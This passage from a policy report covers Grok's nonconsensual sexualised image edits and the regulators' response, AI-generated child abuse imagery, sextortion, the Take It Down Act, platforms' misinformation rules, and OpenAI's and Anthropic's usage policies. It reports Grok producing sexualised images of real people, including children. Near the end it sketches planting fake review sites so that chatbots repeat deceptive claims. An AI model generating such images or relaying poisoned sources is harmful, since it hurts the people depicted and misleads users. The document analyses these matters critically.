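Musk joined in at first, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount in *csam*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt. After reports that users were doing the same to children, he said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". The police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. xAI has sued one user, and a group of people who say they were victims are suing xAI.

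X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* notes that the block applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X was therefore following each country's law rather than adopting a general rule about consent.

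Malaysia restricted access to Grok nationwide on January 12, as Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) reported. The same day, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. When X announced its block, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It said the risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

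The British case has moved slowly. In its October 14 update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had separately found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X had fixed the problem. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings about the images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Publicity and the threat of a fine had led X to alter Grok within three days of the investigation's start.

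The case also exposed a gap in the law. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter one another's content, so it applied when Grok posted a picture on X. But Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for generating the same picture for one user, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

Some governments have tried to ban the tools themselves. The UK confirmed plans to outlaw nudification tools, though Burton notes doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether a ban would reach general-purpose systems like Grok. Minnesota passed a ban that xAI challenged in court in July 2026. Masnick condemns the apps in *nudify* but argues that Minnesota's law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Legislators can easily describe an app that only undresses people, but it is much harder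 to cover general-purpose image editors that can also do this without banning ordinary editing.

### AI-generated child abuse images

The category of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has split differently. Companies' existing bans already covered synthetic CSAM, so none needed a new rule, and British law has banned realistic fake photographs of child abuse since the 1990s. Separating synthetic CSAM from other CSAM mainly helps investigators, who need to know whether there is a child to rescue, and analysts, who want to measure how AI is being used.

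The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, has monitored AI-generated images since 2023. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives the total for 2025 and the rise since 2024. The table's 2024 total is an estimate based on those two figures. The other figures come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

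| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of abuse images, of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 |
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 |

The number of videos grew more than 260-fold from a tiny base. If the last two rows use the same definitions, AI-generated still images fell by about a third, so all of the growth was in video. The IWF put 2,230 of the videos, or 65%, in the most serious category under British law. The first row counts reports, each of which may contain many images, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) says AI material is still a relatively small proportion of all its reports.

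The American figure is much larger, but it mostly reflects one company scanning its AI training data. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, out of 21.3 million in total. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Just over 182,000 of the rest involved someone possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, and this smaller figure is the better guide to what offenders are doing.

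Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed 268 as illegal and acted on them. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the images may come from ordinary editing software. Children may also be more likely to report now that more of them have heard of the service.

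AI-generated material weakens hash matching, the tool that works best against CSAM. Only 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, so a database of known hashes could identify most of the rest. NCMEC shares over 12 million hashes with 78 companies, but they are of little use against files that offenders have just generated or altered with AI.

### Financial sextortion

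In financial sextortion, an offender, often posing as a girl, persuades a teenage boy to send a nude picture and then threatens to share it unless the boy pays. NCMEC began to track it separately in 2022. NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports in 2025, up from over 36,000 the year before (NCMEC, 2026). It knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have killed themselves after becoming victims.

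NCII rules fit sextortion badly because the harm starts with the threat. The offender may never post the picture, and the boy being threatened may pay to make sure nobody sees it. A platform that waits for a matching upload will act too late. It has to look for suspicious accounts, such as a new profile that contacts many teenagers at one school.

*A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Srirag, Masood and colleagues, 2025) lists sextortion under both sexual abuse and economic abuse. The study used software to sort 52,605 pages from Australian support and government websites, and found that 14% concerned sexual abuse and fewer than 1% concerned economic abuse. A boy who thinks of his problem as blackmail over money may therefore find much less help than one who searches for sexual abuse.

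Part of the rise in reports could come from the REPORT Act, which since 2024 has required US companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025. However, the Act doesn't explain the growth before 2024 or the reports that come directly from families.

Meta (2026) announced on December 4 that it had worked with law enforcement and removed over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, but an offender can run many accounts and replace those he loses. Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, concluded in November that the companies' recent changes had not stopped the surge and that some had made young people more vulnerable. NCMEC says offenders now move conversations more quickly to encrypted apps, some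 of which report little or nothing.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. The law made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or faked, and gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the platforms' duties on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) says a platform must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows about. A guide by the law firm Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), explains that the duty applies broadly to websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and that each violation can cost $53,088.

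A victim has to prove far less than she did under copyright law. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists the requirements for a request: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and contact details. She can make a request no matter who took the picture, and digitally generated images also qualify. If the platform doesn't respond within 48 hours, she should report it to the FTC, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

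Forty-eight hours is a demanding limit by recent standards, since companies that NCMEC notified about images of children in 2025 took an average of 2.6 days to remove them. But the law covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. It also requires platforms to remove only identical copies of a reported image, so a victim whose harasser generates a new fake each day must file a new request each day.

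The law also reaches the makers of nudify tools only indirectly. In the first week of enforcement, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer these tools, saying that their sites appeared to lack a way for victims to request removal. The FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the Act by producing fake nudes, and its published template states that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation. A nudify site could in principle comply by adding a complaint form.

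British law requires platforms to act before anyone complains, by taking proportionate measures to keep users from encountering illegal intimate images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images and deepfakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content promptly but sets no deadline in hours. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing intimate images, including faked ones, without consent.

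### Does a fast deadline invite false claims?

Anyone can sign a form stating that a picture is intimate and that they did not consent to it. The Machine Herald's *FTC Begins Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act One Year After Enactment* (2026) reports that Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears platforms will remove too much and compares the law to the DMCA, which people have long misused to take down criticism. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make NCII a crime, opposed the removal provision partly because it lacked safeguards against misuse. Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

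The worry is reasonable because a platform that ignores a valid request risks a $53,088 penalty, while the Act protects one that removes a lawful picture in good faith. Even if a platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, the expected cost of ignoring it is about $530, far more than a single post is likely to earn.

Defenders of the short deadline reply that leaving an intimate image up does more harm than removing a picture wrongly. A platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but a victim can't recall one that strangers have saved, and a longer deadline would give strangers more time to save it. The law is also narrower than the DMCA. A politician who asks a platform to remove an unflattering news report has to point to an intimate image, and a reviewer can see in seconds that there isn't one.

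This answers the objection well for political speech but poorly for lawful nudity. If a stalker poses as an adult performer and asks a site to remove her videos, the reviewer will see the kind of image the law describes and have two days to check whether the request is genuine. Under the DMCA, the performer could file a counter-notice to have her work restored. The Take It Down Act has no such procedure, so she depends on whatever appeal the platform offers.

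## Why were election and health misinformation rules added and then withdrawn?

A moderator can see that a picture shows a naked person, but usually can't tell from a post whether its claim is true. For years the large platforms mostly declined to judge whether posts were true. US law left the choice to them, since it generally protects platforms whether they remove a false post or leave it up. Meta explains in its *Misinformation* policy that it can specify the hateful conduct it bans but can't list every falsehood. Facts change, people know different things, and many false statements are jokes, exaggerations or honest mistakes.

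Voting was an early exception. Before the 2016 US election, Facebook banned false information about where people could vote and when polls opened, according to The Verge's *Facebook expands ban on voting misinformation ahead of US midterms* (2018).

During the 2016 campaign, invented news stories, such as one in which the Pope endorsed Donald Trump, reached large audiences on Facebook. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran accounts that posed as Americans and posted about divisive subjects. Zuckerberg at first called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false stories had influenced the vote, and warned against Facebook becoming an arbiter of truth.

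That December, Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers and left them to judge which stories were false. It marked the stories they rated false and, as Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes, showed them lower in users' feeds.

### What people meant by election misinformation

People often use the phrase for three different problems.

- *False voting information* misstates how, when or where to vote. An example is a post telling people that they can vote by text message. A company can check it with the election authority.
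- *False claims about results* assert, for instance, that fraud changed the outcome. A company has to rely on officials, audits and courts to judge them, and the losing candidate's supporters may distrust all of these.
- *Influence operations* are organised attempts to affect what an audience thinks or does, often through fake accounts. Every post in one may be true, because the deception can lie in who is posting.

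### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook's main category for influence operations is "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which covers accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. For example, one office might run a hundred accounts that pose as Texans and argue about gun rights. Real Texans post the same arguments, so a rule about content would affect them too. Investigators instead look for signs of common control, such as shared devices or accounts created on the same day. Facebook can then remove the whole network without deciding whether any post is true.

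In October 2019 Facebook moved inauthentic behaviour from its misrepresentation policy to a separate section, according to the *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* from the University of Pittsburgh's Pitt Cyber.

The Carnegie Endowment compared the public standards of 13 platforms as of February 2021. It found 154 distinct policies relevant to influence operations, but the platforms rarely used broad terms such as "disinformation" and instead divided the problem into narrower categories such as spam, impersonation and harassment. Carnegie also recorded whether each policy addressed actors, behaviour, content, distribution or effects. Behaviour was the most common, closely followed by content. Forty-seven policies addressed only one of the five, and about half addressed two.

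The researchers suggest that platforms favour rules based on behaviour and content because they can observe both. It is harder to establish a user's real identity, and harder still to establish how a post affects someone's beliefs. But dividing the problem into many narrow rules lets a careful operator push the limits of several without clearly breaking any. Facebook partly addressed this with a catch-all ban on behaviour designed to enable other violations.

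The category has lasted. Meta reports removing more than 200 such networks since 2017, though this doesn't show how many it missed.

### The rules of 2018 to 2021

In October 2018 Facebook extended its voting rule to cover false claims about how to vote, such as the claim that people can vote by text. Twitter dates its civic integrity policy, which covers elections and similar processes, to the same year. YouTube was more cautious. Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020) reported that in February 2020 YouTube said it would remove false claims that a candidate was ineligible for office, but still did not ban political falsehoods in general.

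COVID-19 made the companies more willing to judge whether claims were true, because they could defer to health authorities. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube introduced rules against dangerous falsehoods about the virus in the first half of 2020. In February 2021, Facebook expanded its list of banned claims about COVID-19 and vaccines.

The pandemic also led many Americans to vote by mail, and President Trump repeatedly claimed that this would lead to fraud. Twitter first added a fact-checking label to his posts about mail ballots in May 2020. That September, Twitter said it would label or remove false information intended to undermine confidence in an election. Facebook (2020) planned to label presidential candidates' posts with the declared winner's name if someone contested the result.

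YouTube waited until December 9, more than a month after the vote, to ban new videos claiming that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It had allowed such videos while the claims were spreading fastest.

### The withdrawals of 2022 to 2025

The table lists the main withdrawals. Pitt Cyber's tracker records all of them except Twitter's on COVID-19.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Twitter | Confirms that it no longer acts on claims that the 2020 election was stolen |
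| November 2022 | Meta | Allows such claims about 2020 in political ads |
| November 2022 | Twitter | Stops enforcing its COVID-19 rule |
| June 2023 | YouTube | Allows claims that fraud changed the 2020 result |
| January 2025 | Meta | Announces the end of its US fact-checking programme |
| September 2025 | YouTube | Says it will let creators return whom it had banned under its former COVID-19 and election rules |

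Twitter first cut back enforcement of its election misinformation policy nine months before Musk bought the company. It said that it had designed the policy for use during an election, and Joe Biden had by then been president for a year. The general rule stayed in place. In its August plans for the midterms, Twitter (2022) still listed false information about an election's outcome as covered by the policy. The company narrowed the written rule in 2023, under Musk.

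Meta, by contrast, had no clause on past election results to delete from its misinformation rule. It had dealt with false claims about those results mainly through labels and fact-checkers, so ending its US fact-checking programme removed its main way of limiting them in the US, even though its list of banned claims stayed much the same.

The health rules were withdrawn partly because the COVID-19 emergency ended. The World Health Organization ended its global emergency in May 2023, and that June Meta dropped its COVID-19 rules in countries that had also ended their emergencies. YouTube retired its last separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. Twitter, however, had stopped enforcing its rules before the emergency ended. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2023 lists two misinformation policies, on manipulated media and civic integrity, and none on health.

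### What the rules banned in 2026

The table gives the rules as of the dates shown, all before the November 3 midterms, so it would not include any edits made since the vote.

| Company | False voting information | False claims about past results |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (August) | Removes | No specific ban; uses Community Notes in the US and fact-checkers elsewhere |
| X (June) | Bans, but reserves its label for "critical escalations" | No specific ban; uses Community Notes |
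| YouTube (March) | Removes | No specific ban; may show panels linking to results |
| TikTok (July) | Bans | Bans |

Meta also removes false claims about whether a candidate is running, and false or unverified claims that immigration officers are at a polling place. X's *Civic Integrity* (2025) also forbids false claims about long lines, police activity or closed polling places if the claims could discourage voting. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* still prohibit incitement to obstruct voting and false claims about candidates' eligibility.

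In 2023, YouTube began allowing false claims about the results of the 2020 US election. In June 2024 it still banned such claims about certain German and Brazilian elections, but by March 2026 it had deleted that ban from its policy.

TikTok is the exception among the four. Its guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, ban false claims about "the outcome of an election". TikTok also promised to monitor influence operations and misleading AI-generated content more closely before the midterms, its first major test under new US ownership (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*).

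Companies now often label faked political videos instead of removing them. In January 2020 Facebook said it would remove misleading manipulated media, but Meta's current misinformation rule provides for labeling fakes that break no other rule. The Oversight Board's decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerned a faked video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rape by refugees. In September 2026 a majority of the Board told Meta to remove the video as hate speech. Under the misinformation rule alone, the majority would have required only a prominent label.

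Meta still removes some false claims about vaccines, including that they cause autism, but it allows the claim that COVID-19 vaccines don't prevent infection. The vaccine rule applies when health authorities conclude that a claim is false and likely to lead people to refuse a vaccine, but it doesn't specify which authority to follow when they disagree. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to question the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, while the World Health Organization continued to reject a link.

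### Why did the companies retreat?

The platforms had made some embarrassing mistakes. In October 2020 Twitter and Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. News organisations later authenticated some of the files, and in August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook should not have demoted the story. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, while US intelligence agencies were investigating where the virus came from.

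Mistakes like these are a good reason for caution about unsettled facts, but they don't explain why companies allowed claims about the 2020 result. Courts had rejected dozens of lawsuits over that election, and later evidence did not make the claims more plausible. When YouTube dropped its rule, it argued that removing the claims could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence, not that the claims might be true.

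The timing of some withdrawals fits political pressure better than that of others. Democrats controlled the White House and Congress when Twitter changed course in January 2022. By June 2023, Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and its Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Meta and YouTube's parent company over their contacts with the government about moderation. Before the 2024 election, Republicans were pressing platforms to moderate less and several technology leaders seemed willing to do so, according to The Verge's *Here's how social media platforms are planning to deal with election threats* (2024). YouTube announced the return of banned creators in a letter to the Judiciary Committee's Republican chairman.

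Trump had also sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2021 for suspending him. All three settled in 2025, for a total of about $60 million.

Democrats have instead pressed companies to do more against election misinformation. In August 2026, nineteen lawmakers called Meta's election safeguards inadequate (IANS, *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards*, 2026). In October, senior Democrats asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger protections against false voting information and foreign influence (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026). Democrats controlled neither house of Congress at the time, so they had less power to make the companies comply.

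Cost explains weaker enforcement better than it explains the deleted rules, because keeping a written rule costs almost nothing. According to Pitt Cyber's tracker, Twitter cut 15% of its trust and safety team days before the 2022 midterms, and X cut half its election integrity team in September 2023. PolitiFact examined YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta in 2023 and found that enforcement was inconsistent and that layoffs had hindered fact-checking.

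Staffing and rules seem to go together. *US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) compared five platforms before the 2024 election. Only Snapchat and TikTok had rules that fully covered false claims about the 2020 result, and only those two had clearly not cut their election staff since 2022. Five platforms are too few to show that one caused the other. Staff cuts could also follow from weaker rules, because a company that has decided to judge fewer claims needs fewer people to do it.

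### Do labels, removals and community notes work?

Experimental evidence on warning labels is fairly encouraging, which weakens the companies' doubts as a justification for withdrawing their rules. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments involving about 14,000 people. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 13% and 17%. These were survey experiments, however, and people may behave differently when scrolling through their own feeds.

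The best test of removals came after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed more than 500,000 active users. Sharing of links to unreliable news sites fell, even among remaining users who had followed the suspended accounts. The researchers could not determine how much of the fall the suspensions caused, because the attack also changed what people were discussing.

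Removing posts also changes the discussion that remains. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) simulated removing toxic posts from 5 million political tweets. This changed the discussion about as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, partly because people discuss some topics more abusively than others. The study concerns toxicity, but removing false posts could have a similar effect if people make false claims more often about some topics than others.

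X and Meta now rely heavily on Community Notes in the US. On X, volunteers write notes adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears only if raters who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. Will Oremus of The Atlantic calls this idea clever in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026). The system lets X add context without its own staff deciding what is true.

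Community notes considerably reduce engagement with a post once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts on X for which volunteers had proposed notes. After X attached a note, a post received about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than similar posts without one. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because many people had already shared it before the note appeared.

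Most false posts may never get a note. Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that 93.1% of false election claims had no note, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). If 7% of false posts get a note and a note halves later reposts, notes will reduce reposts of false claims by at most 3.5%, assuming that posts with and without notes are equally popular. The reduction would be larger if notes mostly appear on the most popular posts. NewsGuard did not explain its calculation in the published account, so the 93.1% figure is only a rough guide.

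The requirement for agreement probably makes notes least likely to appear on the most divisive questions, including whether an election was stolen. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) concluded that relying mainly on crowds and automated systems during a fast-moving election was still untested.

None of these studies measured political violence or whether people voted, so they neither confirm nor refute YouTube's argument that removal did little to prevent violence.

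### Why did the rules on voting information survive?

A false polling date is easy to check, and the harm is specific, since someone who believes it may lose their vote. When X revised its policy in 2023, it distinguished deceiving people into "surrendering their right to participate" from "censoring political debate". Hardly anyone publicly defends deceiving voters in this way. The Carnegie Endowment found more generally that platforms' rules were most alike where societies broadly agreed.

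Trump was a powerful defender of the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, and many of his voters believed it. A company that removed the claim had to keep acting against one of the two main US parties. Unequal enforcement alone doesn't prove bias, because a neutral rule would have the same result if one party's supporters made more of the false claims. Once the winner had taken office, the claim could also no longer stop anyone from voting in that election.

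A false claim that an election was stolen could still do harm in other ways, which is the best argument for keeping the rule. The people who attacked the Capitol believed the 2020 election had been stolen, and someone who thinks officials rig elections may not vote in the next one.

Republican pressure is unlikely to be the only reason platforms treat voting information differently. Bluesky, a smaller network popular with liberals who left X, had little reason to please Republicans, yet Bluesky (2026) promised to remove voter suppression content while welcoming debate about the voting process. Debate covers more than false claims, so this doesn't show that Bluesky would leave up every false claim about an election result.

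The distinction is hard to apply to some posts. Meta removes misinformation about whether a vote will be counted, so it should remove a false post saying that officials will throw away mail ballots next week. The rule does not cover a post saying that officials threw them away in 2020, although a reader could conclude from either post that a mail ballot might not be counted.

X has kept its written rule on voting information but weakened its enforcement. In November 2025 the company reorganised the policy and defined more formally which events it covered, according to Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*. But when a user reports a post under that policy, X now treats the report as a request for a Community Note. Even if volunteers agree on a note, it doesn't reduce the post's distribution, and it may appear only after people have missed the vote.

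## How did AI developers write and revise their lists?

In 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, an early language model. For about the first two years, it reviewed their applications before release, whereas social media companies mostly judge posts that users have already written.

### OpenAI, from reviewing applications to one list

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts. A reviewer could apply the rule on tweet generators without reading the tweets they produced. OpenAI called its rules "Use case guidelines" at the time and sorted products into those it almost always approved, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case.

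An approved product, such as a tutoring app, could still produce a racist reply. In November 2021 OpenAI added content guidelines, which restricted the generated text itself.

OpenAI stopped reviewing developers' applications before launch in late 2022. In October it let developers launch without waiting for approval, and on November 9 it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, whose users typed their requests directly, so there was no outside application to review. On February 15, 2023, OpenAI combined its use-case and content policies into one set of usage policies.

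In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the merged policy with separate guidance for different services, and in October 2025 it returned to a single set of rules for all of them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covers most harms in one line, such as "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation".

The next revision took effect on November 20, 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers, clearer requirements for high-stakes uses, and approval requirements for law enforcement, national security and companies that resell direct access to its models. The revised policy also has a long section on training other models, which bars users from using OpenAI's models to write training data for a model meant as an alternative to OpenAI's, grade that model's answers or select its training tasks.

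OpenAI justifies this section by arguing that a model trained on its models' outputs can gain their capabilities without their safeguards. But the ban applies to models that compete with OpenAI's even if they have safeguards, and it might not apply to a model without safeguards that doesn't compete. Safety may be one motive, but the wording fits a commercial motive better.

### What happened to "military and warfare"?

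Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted those words when it rewrote the policy that month but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It did not mention the deletion in its changelog, where it wrote only that it had made the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

The old wording excluded a whole sector and, taken literally, would have stopped an army office from using the model to summarise a training manual. OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old rule allowed useful national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with a US defence research agency. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the new language "remains vague and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement". She also pointed to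 OpenAI's close partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor.

OpenAI's November 2026 policy is more explicit about who decides. It bans weapons development, procurement and use. It also bans national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. The company can exempt a particular partner from some of its other rules. The policy requires every customer to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

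Anthropic has listed "battlefield management" as a forbidden use since 2023, and in 2026 it also prohibited software for targeting and fire control, and fitting weapons to drones. But since at least June 2024, its policy has also allowed it to adapt the restrictions to the work of some government customers through contracts. Neither company's public list therefore shows what a particular government agency may do with that company's models.

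### Anthropic's policy, line by line

Anthropic's version history lists five usage policies, effective September 2023, June 6, 2024, June 26, 2024, September 2025 and November 12, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The first, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), had seven headings that applied to everyone and prohibited seven more uses only for businesses. The *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced these with twelve headings for all users.

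The table compares the texts of June 6, 2024, September 2025 and November 2026.

| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings that apply to all users | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Politics | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deception, disruption and voter targeting | Drops the specific ban on voter targeting |
| Attacks on computers | Two lines under privacy | A separate section | A separate section with eight points |
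| Weapons | A general ban | Also names CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives | Also names weapons software and armed drones |
| Networks of fake accounts and sites | Rules under several headings | Rules under several headings | A separate section, which covers the sources AI systems use |
| Cruelty towards AI models | No rule | No rule | Bans it if "sustained and needless" |
| Automatically generated news for publication | Requires human review and disclosure | Requires human review and disclosure | No longer on the high-risk list |

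Anthropic broadened its rule on political uses of Claude before later narrowing it. In 2023 the rule barred only businesses from using Claude for campaigning or lobbying. In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to everyone and prohibited promoting any political "candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, this would have stopped a student from asking for help with a persuasive essay for a carbon tax. The company's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, mentioned refinements and more detail about whom the policy covered, but did not mention politics.

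Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it had adopted the broad ban because it did not know how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users had since complained that the ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 Anthropic prohibited only deceptive or disruptive uses and those that targeted voters. In 2026, as Rijo noticed, it dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". A campaign may now use Claude to tailor honest messages to different voters if it follows the privacy rules.

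Anthropic kept its rules on false claims when it relaxed its political ones, unlike the big social media platforms. It still prohibits false or misleading information about candidates, policies, voting procedures and election security, and about medical and scientific matters. Such rules are probably easier for Anthropic to defend, because it has to decide only whether its own product should help write a claim, while Meta and YouTube have to decide whether to delete what a politician's supporters say in public.

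Anthropic's rules on computer attacks became a separate category as its products changed. In 2023 the company listed unauthorised access to computers alongside spam and scams, and in 2024 it moved the rule under privacy. By 2025 it was selling Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and had published a report on people misusing its models. That September it gave computer attacks their own section, citing the risks of malware and large-scale attacks. The 2026 text covers, for example, finding vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, building botnets and creating hidden remote-access tools. It exempts authorised security research, and researchers can apply for looser automatic safeguards.

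Anthropic did not mention its new weapons wording in the 2025 announcement. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* found the change by comparing the old and new policies. OpenAI's announcement of the edit to its military clause was similarly incomplete.

Anthropic's June 2024 policy did not name NCII, but its current *Usage Policy* does. Claude was already not supposed to write or depict most NCII, because Anthropic had banned sexually explicit content since 2023. The new rule also covers conduct that may involve no sexually explicit output, such as threatening to share an image or writing the code for a nudify app. This includes some of the sextortion cases and tools that earlier rules about images covered poorly.

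Anthropic narrowed some of its bans even as its list grew. In 2024 it forbade users to depict graphic violence or animal cruelty. By November 2026 it forbade them only to promote, trivialise or glorify either one, which leaves more room for war novels. It had also dropped its 2023 ban on sports betting and its specific bans on multi-level marketing and payday loans, though it still forbids pyramid schemes and predatory lending.

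Between June 2024 and November 2026, the number of bullet points under the headings for all users rose from 68 to 88. The sections on computer attacks and weapons account for about half of the increase. These counts do not reflect that the rule on violence became narrower.

Anthropic's 2026 policy also lets it limit or close an account if it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy required it to learn of one. Rijo notes that Anthropic added warnings to the list of possible responses. The 2023 policy had included warnings, but the 2024 rewrite removed them.

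### Fake sources and cruelty to Claude

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the new section on deceptive campaigns to misuse the company had found. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this under its rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so the new section mostly combines existing rules. It borrows Facebook's phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which also appeared in Anthropic's 2023 policy but not in its June 2024 one.

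In one line of the section, Anthropic addresses a newer problem by banning the use of Claude to plant deceptive material for search engines or AI systems to find. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and several sites that agree can look like independent confirmation. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a dubious supplement could create ten sites that pose as unrelated reviewers and praise it, and this could work even if no person visited them.

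People have long built fake sites to raise a page's position in search results. With ordinary search, the reader sees a list of links and may notice that the sites look alike, but a chatbot may merge them into one confident answer. Anthropic bans using Claude to make these sites, whichever chatbot later reads them, so the rule also protects people who use other companies' models.

Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude has no close precedent on social media, because it protects the product. Anthropic says the rule applies only in extreme cases where someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). It does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic put the rule in a section that it called "Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content" in 2024. It has since renamed the section to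 refer to "conduct", which fits the rule better.

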